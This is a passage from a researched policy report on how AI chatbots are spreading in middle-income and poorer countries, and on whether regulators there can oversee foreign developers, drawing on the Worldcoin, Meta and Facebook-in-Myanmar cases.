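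That average is a poor guide to AI use in middle-income countries. In the first half of 2025, Jordan and Morocco both had incomes of around $4,000 per person, but Microsoft put AI use at 25.4% in Jordan and 10.5% in Morocco. Colombia was at 20.4%, well above Kazakhstan at 12.7%, though Kazakhstan's income was nearly twice as high. Japan, much richer than any of them, was at 16.7%. The gap between Norway and Burundi clearly follows income, but income leaves much of the variation among the countries between them unexplained, so governments in that middle range have no reason to assume that income fixes their country's rate.

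Internet access explains a large part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. According to Microsoft, about 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South are online. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives about 31% for the North and 23% for the South. So the North's rate of AI use is about 1.3 times the South's among people with internet access, compared with 1.8 times across the whole population.

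Misra and colleagues examined the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with enough data for separate estimates. On average, 9% of working-age people in these countries used AI, compared with 17% across all 111 countries. But among people who were online, the average was 23%, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used AI, but 34% of those online did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10% and 33%. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle in these countries was access rather than a lack of demand.

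Misra and colleagues are probably right about access, but their rates for people online look too high. Those people are disproportionately urban and educated, and the ones Microsoft can observe also own computers. The researchers note that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly. The full table also contains some absurd results for countries that share a regional average. It shows 55% of online Burundians using AI, a higher rate than Norway's, because Burundi is assigned the East African average and very few Burundians are online. The researchers sensibly left such countries out of their comparison, but anyone who downloads the table could easily miss this.

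Language also seems to affect AI adoption. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) used a regression to separate the effect of language from those of income and population. They found that countries where people mainly speak low-resource languages had about 20% fewer AI users than otherwise expected, so a country with an expected rate of 10% would have 8%. Other differences between these countries, such as the amount of local content online, could also explain the gap, but a language effect is plausible, since a chatbot that writes poor Hausa is less useful to someone who reads only Hausa.

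AI use in South Korea rose as models got better at Korean. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. AI use in the country rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) treats this as encouraging for countries whose languages have little training data. It also credits government policy and a craze for turning photos into images in the style of Studio Ghibli's animation, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better Korean. Microsoft also notes that Korean is not a low-resource language. Companies had plenty of Korean text to train on and a rich market to sell to.

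On this evidence, AI has let very few people skip a stage. M-Pesa worked by text message on basic phones, but most chatbots need an internet connection, and a third of people in the South are not online. The case for leapfrogging is stronger for people who already have a smartphone and a data plan. Many of them have never had easy access to a doctor, lawyer or tutor, and they seem to take up AI about as readily as people online in richer countries.

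### Growth from a low base

The World Bank estimated that in 2025 ChatGPT reached 24% of internet users in high-income countries but only 0.7% in low-income ones. Adoption was growing faster in poorer countries, though. OpenAI reported that year that it was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

Both findings can be true. Suppose use grows by 25% a year in rich countries and by 100% in poor ones. After a year, use would rise from 24% to 30% in the rich countries and from 0.7% to 1.4% in the poor ones. The gap would widen by more than five percentage points, even though use grew four times as fast in the poor countries. High growth rates are also easy to achieve at the start, so they are weak evidence of where adoption will level off.

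The World Bank's estimate is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. Microsoft's separate estimate for Rwanda, a low-income country, is that 17% of people online used AI in the first half of 2025. Part of the gap arises because the World Bank's figure covers only ChatGPT while Microsoft counts many services, but rival chatbots alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference. The methods may matter more, since an earlier World Bank study estimated use from website traffic, which can miss people who use an app, whereas Microsoft extrapolates from computer owners. Rwanda's true figure could well lie between the two. A household survey would better serve anyone who needs to know it, such as a health ministry planning for chatbot advice.

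In Microsoft's country figures, AI use did not grow fastest in the poorest countries. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose, relative to its starting level, by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. It also rose quickly in Laos (31%) and Cambodia (25%), from some of the lowest rates in the world. The increase was about 24% in India, 19% in the United States and only 11% in Kenya. In the following quarter, Japan had the largest relative rise, from 22.5% to 24.7%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

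Kenya's slow growth gives some reason to doubt that AI will spread there the way mobile money did. The estimate may be too low if Kenyans mostly use AI on phones or inside WhatsApp. But a survey of people who are already online isn't enough to show that AI is spreading quickly through the country.

### Depth of use

These figures are weak evidence of how much people depend on AI. Microsoft counts a student who uses a chatbot for one essay the same as a programmer who works with one all day. People depend on AI if they would lose something important if the service stopped, and user counts don't measure that.

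Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Indian use of Claude was therefore concentrated in the software industry. Losing access to Claude could badly hurt India's software companies, but most Indian clinics and schools would not notice. Claude is especially popular with programmers, however, so coding makes up a smaller share of India's overall AI use than of its Claude use.

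Payment is another rough measure of the depth of adoption. Microsoft noted that by the end of 2025 South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. India had fewer subscribers than South Korea, even though Microsoft estimated that it had more than ten times as many AI users. A poor family with no affordable alternative may still depend on a free chatbot more than a Korean office worker depends on a paid one, although the office worker is worth more to OpenAI.

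A business can also depend on AI in ways that are not reflected in a count of individual users. If a bank in Nairobi uses a foreign model to screen loan applications, its customers are affected even if they have never used a chatbot. AIport makes this point about companies and public bodies in general, whose internal tools Microsoft mostly cannot see. For a regulator, a list of the banks, hospitals and ministries that use a model would be more useful than a national adoption rate.

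### Free subscriptions from mobile operators

Companies have gone further in giving AI away in India than anywhere else. In July 2025 Airtel, one of the country's largest mobile operators, offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search service. In October its bigger rival, Jio, announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, at first for customers aged 18 to 25 with unlimited 5G plans. From November 2025 OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan, directly to people in India who signed up during the promotion.

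The headline numbers count everyone who could claim an offer, whether or not they used it. By Microsoft's estimates, India gained about 34 million users of any kind of AI between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, less than a tenth of the number of customers Airtel had offered its deal to. The offers may have had a larger effect than this suggests, because people claimed them on phones and Microsoft mostly observes computers. They may also have moved existing users from one chatbot to another or from a free version to a better one, which would not add to the total.

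The first Airtel subscriptions were due to run out in July 2026, and the first Jio ones last until the end of April 2027. When a free plan ends, customers can start paying, go back to the free version or switch to a competitor. Their choice is much better evidence of dependence than the number who signed up. If most move to another free chatbot, they don't depend much on any single developer, and the government would do less harm by restricting one.

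An operator decides who gets the offer but cannot directly change the chatbot's answers. Google trains the Gemini models behind the Jio offer and sets their instructions and filters. Perplexity lets subscribers choose other companies' models as well as its own. It writes the instructions those models receive and decides which search results they see, but the companies that trained the models decided what they would refuse. An operator that received a complaint about dangerous medical advice would therefore have to pass it to Perplexity or Google, and Perplexity might have to pass it to another developer.

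### Assistants inside messaging apps

In much of the world, people can use AI without installing anything new. Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp, and the Chinese messaging app WeChat has one called Yuanbao. This route could matter more than any other for people with cheap phones and small data plans, who already use these apps every day. It is also the route the Microsoft figures are most likely to miss.

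Meta controls nearly everything about its own assistant, including the model, the filters and where the button appears on the screen. Control over other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp is divided. The company that runs the chatbot writes its instructions and may add filters, a model developer has usually done the safety training, and Meta decides whether to allow the chatbot on WhatsApp. A small health service like AwaDoc could quickly improve its chatbot's instructions on malaria, but it could not retrain a large model it rents from another company.

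In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service from January 2026. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Meta later made exceptions for Italy and Brazil after their competition authorities intervened. The dispute was about competition rather than safety, but it showed that the owner of a messaging app can cut off millions of people's access to a chatbot through that app at once, and that a regulator in a middle-income country such as Brazil can sometimes get an exception.

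### DeepSeek and open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that could compete with leading American ones. It offered a free chatbot on the web and on phones, and published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions.

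Microsoft gives several reasons for DeepSeek's success in Africa. The chatbot was free and needed no credit card, which many Africans do not have. DeepSeek and partners such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei also promoted it there and built it into telecom services. American services were unavailable or restricted in some of the countries where DeepSeek did best, though that applies more to Cuba and Russia than to most of Africa. Microsoft sells competing products and has a large stake in OpenAI, so it has an interest in presenting DeepSeek's rise as a challenge to the United States. Its estimate is still informative, but AI use in most African countries is low, so a multiple of two to four could describe a modest number of people.

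The estimate is also weak evidence that Africans are running their own models, because Microsoft tracks visits to DeepSeek's own service, where the company runs the model on its servers and controls it just as Google controls Gemini. A Kenyan start-up that downloaded the open weights and ran them on its own computers would not appear in that data. Commentators often conflate using the free chatbot with running the model independently.

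Whoever runs a copy of a model's weights, such as a telecom operator, controls its instructions and filters. Few small companies have the computers and skilled staff to run a large model well, so many would rent a copy from a cloud company. The cloud company may add its own filters, and the customer may not know exactly what they block.

### Contracts for public services

Governments also spread AI by buying it or agreeing to distribute it. In December 2025, El Salvador and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a plan to provide the company's chatbot, Grok, to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The country has only about six million people. Microsoft's figures would not include much of this use because they leave out children under 15.

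With a hosted model like Grok, the developer controls the training, and the government's influence depends on its contract. In the contract, the government could ask for stricter filters for children, reports on serious errors or notice before the company replaces the model. If the contract doesn't cover updates, the company could replace a version the ministry has tested with one that nobody there has seen, even during the school year. Nigeria's GovGuide runs on open-weight models, so its local partner could keep an old version running if it had the money and skills.

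People who get a free chatbot from a mobile operator such as Airtel can still use another one, but a school contract usually makes the choice for pupils. A pupil whose homework depends on Grok cannot switch to Gemini even if Gemini explains fractions better in her language, so the ministry takes on a responsibility for the choice that Airtel did not.

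## Oversight capacity: laws on paper and the means to enforce them

A ministry that puts the same chatbot in every school needs to be able to find out when the chatbot gives pupils bad answers and get the developer to fix them. A health regulator needs much the same abilities when people ask AI Mode about a child's fever. A country can pass a modern AI law and still be unable to do either. Kenya and Nigeria, however, have both acted against large foreign technology companies without an AI law.

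### What a regulator needs

Oversight first requires a law that covers the harm. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a database of 121 economies. Almost all of them have a data protection law, and 43 require companies to tell people when a machine makes a decision about them. Such rules help someone whose bank uses software to refuse a loan. They do little about a chatbot that recommends the wrong malaria drug, because the chatbot has not decided anything about the user.

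The law also has to reach suppliers abroad. Writing this into a statute is easy, and Kenya's Data Protection Act already applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Kenya. Collecting a fine from such a company or inspecting its servers is harder, and usually requires a local office, a licence that the state can withdraw, or help from the company's home country.

Comparable figures on regulators' staff and budgets are scarce, so the best evidence is a survey. In low-income countries, 43% of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. Agencies in rich and poor countries alike have a reason to say they need more money, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in resources. Some regulators try to build skills with a sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company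 tests its product against the rules. Sandboxes for financial technology have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million each. A regulator that only observes the trial can let companies shape the rules.

Anyone can test a public chatbot by asking it questions. Oladimeji and colleagues tested six models in Hausa without any legal powers, and NAFDAC could do the same with a few nurses and a list of common illnesses. But from outside the company, NAFDAC could not test a model before its release, read the system prompt, or find out whether the developer has replaced the version it tested last month.

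A regulator also needs reports of what has gone wrong. For medical advice from chatbots, clinics would be a better source of these reports than users. NAFDAC already collects reports of bad reactions to medicines, and a nurse could file a similar report when a patient has followed a chatbot's advice.

Finally, the penalty has to matter to the company. This depends on the size of the fine relative to the company's revenue, and on how much the company would lose if the government closed the market.

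### AI laws and bills in five countries

| Country | AI law or bill in late 2026 | Data protection law and its highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | In force since January 2026; 5% of the previous year's revenue for illegal transfers abroad |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in 2024; lower house put off its vote until after the October 2026 elections | In force since 2020; 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation |
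| India | No general AI law; voluntary guidelines since November 2025 | Passed in 2023, with most duties starting later; 2.5 billion rupees (just under $30 million) |
| Nigeria | Bill at its third reading in July 2026 | In force since 2023; for major data handlers, 10 million naira or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| Kenya | Bill that a Senate committee wants to drop | In force since 2019; 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |

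Vietnam has gone furthest. The World Bank counts it among six economies outside the European Union with a general AI law, along with Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uzbekistan. Like the EU's law, Vietnam's sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. Systems already in use got a year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance, so some of the most sensitive ones have until September 2027. A general chatbot may not count as a high-risk health system, a difficulty NAFDAC also has with its definition of medical software. Little information is available so far on how any of the six enforces its law.

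Brazil's bill would ban manipulative AI, social scoring and real-time biometric identification. In June 2026, the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, said deputies were still working on the text and a vote depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). Companies still had to meet strict requirements that the Superior Electoral Court had set for the campaign.

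People are also using the bill to settle other arguments about AI. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that speakers at a debate in August wanted it to protect journalism and copyright without holding back innovation. A separate consumer bill may be more useful to someone with a complaint. It would give people a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination. A committee approved it in June, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

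Without waiting for either bill, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI models on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to notify users and let them object.

India has far more AI users than the other four countries. Its government has chosen to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidelines, but it can also block services, a power that companies take very seriously. In 2020 it blocked TikTok, whose largest market outside China was India, along with dozens of other Chinese apps. Blocking removes a service rather than improving it, so a government that wants a chatbot to give better answers in Hindi has to bargain by threatening to block it.

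Nigeria's bill seemed close to becoming law in July, when ThisDay reported that it would be ready within weeks, but in September an analysis on allAfrica still treated the country's AI rules as unfinished. Nigerian agencies already see risks in their own fields. The Nigeria Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank customers' savings, has named algorithmic bias as a material risk to financial stability, according to allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026). It can therefore ask banks about the models they use, whether or not the bill passes.

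Kenya's bill would have created a commissioner with powers to register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints, an authority to set standards, and an advisory committee. It set fines of up to 5 million shillings or a percentage of annual turnover, and prison terms of up to two years for offences such as harmful deepfakes. The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October 2026 because it thought the penalties and paperwork would drive out local developers (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). In December the committee was advising the full Senate not to proceed, and wanted legislation to wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

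The committee's concern about local companies was reasonable, since a fine of 5 million shillings could close a Nairobi start-up, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in that much every few seconds. But this difference supports fines that grow with a company's turnover, which the bill already offered as an alternative. The data protection law still in force caps fines at 5 million shillings, however large the company. Dropping the bill would also leave Kenya without the power to audit AI systems, which would have been more useful against a foreign developer than the fines.

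### The African Union strategy and the drafts in Ethiopia and Morocco

In 2024, the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. In it, the Union asks member states to write their own strategies, set up institutions and fund them. The strategy is not binding, and the Union could not fine a developer that ignored it.

Over a dozen African countries have adopted national AI policies, starting with Mauritius in 2018, and some are now preparing laws. Ethiopia and Kenya have draft laws that follow the EU in sorting AI systems by risk, and Morocco is working on a law too. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue that copying the EU is a mistake, because its law assumes well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. They point out that many African countries passed data protection laws modeled on Europe's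 but never set up an authority to enforce them, or set one up without enough money to do its work.

Their criticism fits Ethiopia better than Morocco. A Moroccan company that sells data services to European clients already has to meet European standards, so a similar law at home costs it little and may win it customers. Ethiopia has much less of that trade, and the main burden of a complicated law there is the time it takes from the few officials who understand it.

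### Two explanations of the lag

The more common explanation is that AI has moved faster than the people who are supposed to oversee it. Whitehead (2026), in *When Governance Architecture Is Not Governance*, presents Africa's momentum in AI as real but lacking real governance beneath it. CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?* argues more specifically that a national strategy can list priorities and principles without settling who approves a system, who monitors it once it is running and who answers for it when it fails. The Nigerian government, for example, launched its GovGuide chatbot in May 2026, two months before the AI bill reached its third reading.

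Sidney (2026), a lawyer who works on AI policy, disagrees. His Tech Policy Press essay, *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, argues that African governments are often early to regulate AI. They already do so through data protection law, limits on automated decisions and conditions for selling to the state, even if nobody calls these AI laws. In some respects, their rules on automated decisions are more explicit than American ones. Sidney worries about "governance without power", meaning rules that foreign companies can safely ignore. He says this power comes from access to a market, the volume of government purchases, control over data and infrastructure, and the ability to audit and punish.

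Neither side thinks the existing rules do enough, but they would spend money differently. If the problem is missing institutions, a government should hire inspectors and finish its AI law. If the problem is weak bargaining power, more inspectors in one country will not help much, and Sidney would put the effort into common purchasing conditions and joint negotiation with suppliers.

Sidney is right that African countries have more rules covering AI than a count of their AI statutes suggests. But he goes too far in treating data protection law as AI regulation in general. The common complaint that rules are missing is correct about bad advice from a chatbot.

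Data protection is where African regulators have tried to enforce their rules against large foreign companies, so those cases are the best test of the regulators' power.

### Kenya and Worldcoin

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to found. It used a device called the Orb to scan people's irises, so that each person could prove they were human and had signed up only once. In Kenya, people received 25 Worldcoin tokens for a scan, worth about 8,000 shillings, according to Nairobi Law Monthly, and crowds came to register.

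In August 2023 the data protection commissioner complained to the High Court, which ordered Worldcoin to stop processing new biometric data until it had heard the case, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported. A parliamentary committee found that the company had kept operating after court orders, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). By October the commissioner had issued an enforcement notice and had also found that Worldcoin had sent sensitive data out of Kenya without confirming that it would be protected abroad.

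The final ruling came on 5 May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group. Justice Roselyne Aburili held that the collection was illegal and unconstitutional and treated the payment as an inducement, according to The Standard's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion* reports that the court gave Worldcoin seven days to delete the iris and facial data under the commissioner's supervision.

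The Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that the scans were on servers in Germany and that officials from the commissioner's office travelled there. The office publicly confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, 29 months after the first court order and eight months after the seven-day deadline. The data may have been deleted some time earlier, since the office had already told the court that it was gone.

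Worldcoin complied with Kenya's order even though the company was foreign and the data was on another continent, which suggests that African rules can bind foreign companies. But Worldcoin was in some ways easy to police. It needed Orbs, staff and rented halls in Kenya, and anyone could see the queues. Compliance was also simple to check, because it depended only on whether the files were still on a server. An order to make a chatbot's malaria advice safer would be harder to check, because someone would have to define "safer" and retest the answers after every update.

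### Nigeria and Meta

Two Nigerian agencies have fined Meta over its handling of personal data, with very different results. The competition and consumer regulator, the FCCPC, acted first, in a joint investigation with the data protection authority. The investigation began in May 2021 with a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection and consumer rights*. The regulator's website gives a start date of 2020 but also a duration of 38 months, which matches May 2021 to July 2024.

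Meta offered remedies in April 2024, but the regulator judged them inadequate and imposed a $220 million penalty in July, according to *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024) by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Meta challenged the order before a tribunal and lost in April 2025. The tribunal told Meta to pay the penalty within 60 days, pay $35,000 in investigation costs, return to its 2016 data-sharing policy, and stop passing WhatsApp data to Facebook without users' consent, according to 21st Century Chronicle.

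Meta responded by warning that it might reconsider its operations in Nigeria if regulation there became "increasingly unfavourable", as MFWA's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for ‘violations’* reported. The fine was about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, so the money alone seems unlikely to drive the company out. The orders on data sharing, and the possibility that other countries would copy them, may have worried Meta more. Meta did not leave, and in May 2026 it was a partner in the launch of GovGuide.

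The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, in its own case, fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 after a 17-month investigation. The fine was for using the data of more than 60 million Nigerians without explicit consent and for other violations, according to WeeTracker's *Secret Meta Deal Saw Nigeria Waive USD 32.8 M Fine* (2026). It came to about 55 cents for each person affected. Meta contested the fine, and the two sides then settled. Tech Labari's *Nigeria Fined Meta $32 Million For Privacy Violations* gives the settlement date as 30 October 2025.

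Meta's lawyer asked the judge to enter the company's settlement with Nigeria as the court's judgment, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute* (2025), but the terms did not become public until the following spring. AllAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* reports that Nigeria had written off the whole $32.8 million fine, released Meta from liability and softened the obligations it had first imposed.

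A settlement can make sense for a regulator with few lawyers, because a promise the company keeps this year may be worth more than a fine the state collects after five years of appeals. The secrecy is harder to defend, because neither Nigerians nor officials in other countries considering a similar case could tell whether the regulator had made a good bargain.

Sidney's explanation fits these cases better than the usual one. In both countries the law was in force and the regulator used it, but then had difficulty getting a large company to comply. However, regulators' power varied more than his phrase suggests. Within one year, Nigeria's competition regulator won a $220 million ruling against Meta, after rejecting the company's offer and defending its order before a tribunal, while the data protection commission dropped its claim for a seventh of that sum, settling before any court had ruled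 on its fine. The size of the Nigerian market explains little of this difference, because it was the same for both agencies.

A case from the Philippines involved an AI product directly and moved much faster. In January 2026 the government blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a 2012 cybercrime law because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI had added safeguards, the World Bank reports. Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok, so the safeguards can't be attributed to the Philippines alone. The harm was also obvious to anyone who saw the images, unlike the harm from subtly wrong medical advice.

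### Richer countries and the size of the gap

Rich countries also have trouble enforcing their laws. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, 20 million euros for unlawfully processing the data of people in Italy. According to the World Bank, the fine remains unenforced and the company has not deleted the data. Kenya, a much poorer country, did get Worldcoin to delete the data it had collected there, probably because Worldcoin had a subsidiary in Germany and wanted to keep signing up users around the world, while Clearview had little business in Italy to protect. Enforcement may therefore depend less on the regulator's wealth than on whether the company has something to lose.

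British regulators in fields from health to finance told researchers at the Alan Turing Institute that they lacked AI-specific skills and knowledge. The EU has put off most of its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027. A World Bank assessment of data protection in 53 economies found that countries at every income level fell short of the minimum needed to implement and enforce their rules, even where the laws were strong. Few of the 53 were in Asia, so the result may not hold for India or Vietnam.

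Whether rich and poor countries differ more in oversight capacity or in AI adoption depends on which adoption figures are used. Data protection authorities in low-income countries were about three times as likely as those in high-income countries to report a badly inadequate budget. The gap in AI use looks smaller in Microsoft's estimates, where the North's rate is 1.8 times the South's, but Microsoft's South includes China, Brazil and many other countries that are not especially poor. The adoption gap is much larger than the capacity gap in the World Bank's figures for ChatGPT, which use the same income groups as the budget survey. In those figures, internet users in high-income countries were 34 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries.

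The claim that AI spreads faster than oversight capacity may be least true in the poorest countries, where few people use AI yet. It is more plausible in middle-income countries such as Jordan, where Microsoft estimated that AI use was above the Global North average in early 2025. Regulators there are unlikely to have the budgets to oversee that much use.

Population matters too, because much of the cost of oversight is fixed. Suppose a team to test chatbots in a country's main languages costs $200,000 a year. That would be one cent per user in a country with 20 million users, but a dollar per user in a country with 200,000. Nigeria could afford such a team far more easily than Niger, but Niger's health ministry could use the Hausa results if the Nigerians published them.

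## Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia: a service that spread before its moderation did

Facebook's record in Myanmar and Ethiopia is a closer parallel to a chatbot that gives dangerous answers in Hausa than Kenya's case against Worldcoin or Nigeria's fines against Meta, which were about personal data. People read harmful material on a foreign service, in languages its safety systems handled badly, and their governments could not or would not make the company do better. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, received warnings before the worst violence in both countries.

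### Myanmar goes online

Only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012, when a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. In 2014 two foreign operators, Telenor and Ooredoo, began selling SIM cards for about $1.50, and mobile data soon became cheap enough for many families. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population, according to the Reuters investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018). Many of these users visited no other website. The government did not allow private daily newspapers again until 2013, so people had few established news sources to check a rumour against.

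Facebook relied mainly on users to report hateful posts and on paid reviewers to judge them. Most of the reviewers worked abroad for a contractor, Accenture, and at first almost none could read Burmese. A reviewer in Manila who handled posts from Myanmar told Stecklow that when the team didn't understand a post's language, they said so and left the problem to Facebook. The table combines Stecklow's figures with Facebook's own count for November 2018 and an estimate of users that month from Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

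| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 1 | – | – |
| Early 2015 | 2 | – | – |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| Spring 2018 | About 63 | 18 million | 290,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | 200,000 |

Former reviewers said they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that their training favoured leaving posts up. Facebook replied that it set no quota. A review often took more than 48 hours, according to AdNews' *Facebook 'losing the battle' to combat hate speech in Myanmar*. By then, most of a post's eventual viewers had probably seen it.

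Software could not make up for the missing reviewers, partly because of how people typed Burmese. The Unicode standard gives each character its own number, which computers use to store text. Most people in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi, which reused some of those numbers for other shapes and stored some letters in a different order. The vowel *e*, for example, appears to the left of its consonant, but Unicode stores it after the consonant and Zawgyi stores it before. A filter that looks for the Unicode spelling of a word can therefore miss the same word in Zawgyi, even though the two look the same to a reader. A Facebook official acknowledged to Stecklow that fonts made it hard for the company's systems to identify slurs.

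Facebook's translation tool was also poor. Stecklow found a post from August 2017 that urged people to kill every "kalar" in Myanmar, using a slur for Muslims. Facebook translated this into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation doesn't prove that its filters would have missed the post. But the post was still online a year later.

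### The UN's findings and Facebook's response

Activists and researchers began warning Facebook in 2013 about hatred of Muslims on its platform. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who had worked in Myanmar, gave a talk about the problem at the company's headquarters. In August 2017 the army began an operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and about 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh.

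A UN fact-finding mission told the Human Rights Council in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining" role in the violence, according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. In its August report, the mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", although it had improved in recent months, according to Silicon Republic. The mission had experienced this itself when Facebook dismissed the UN five times over calls to murder a human rights worker, according to The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018).

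The mission did not try to measure how much violence Facebook had caused, but it wanted an independent investigation into the question. On the day the report came out, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, the military's television network, and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers, CyberScoop reported.

In November 2018 Facebook (2018) published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, and accepted the conclusion that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. By then it had hired 99 native speakers as reviewers and set up a team for Myanmar. According to Global Voices, Facebook also said that in the second quarter of 2018 it had found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. That percentage makes Facebook's detection look better than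 it was, because it leaves out posts that both the software and the users missed.

In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, and put the number of Rohingya killed at about 10,000, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judges examined 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to. The military had published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech on 36 of them in the second half of 2017, according to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026). The court treated the campaign as part of the evidence that Myanmar intended genocide, and thought it had helped create an atmosphere conducive to the violence. But it rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts were direct incitement to genocide.

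Meta was not a party to the case, because the court only hears disputes between states. The judgment is good evidence that the military used Facebook to turn people against the Rohingya. But it gives no way to estimate how many lives better moderation would have saved, because the army also had its own television network and the soldiers to carry out the attacks.

The improvements of 2018 were only partly effective, or only partly lasted. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 hateful Facebook posts from August 2025 to July 2026, more than half of them about the Rohingya. Within a month, 132 had disappeared. The group reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts, and Facebook took down three. It removed 13 more after appeals, leaving 84, or 36% of the total. Facebook rejected most of the reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours,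 so the group suspected that some had expired in a queue unread.

The sample was not random, and some of the 132 posts may have disappeared because their authors deleted them. The group also had no earlier test for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether moderation in Myanmar had got worse. Worldwide, though, Facebook's removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, after Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that the company would remove less content.

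### Ethiopia and the lawsuit in Nairobi

War broke out in Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray in November 2020. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that nearly a year earlier David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian groups to report dangerous posts. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, told the British Parliament in October 2021 that the company's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six main languages. Meta said the following month that it had hired more staff who spoke Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, four of the more than 80 languages Ethiopians speak.

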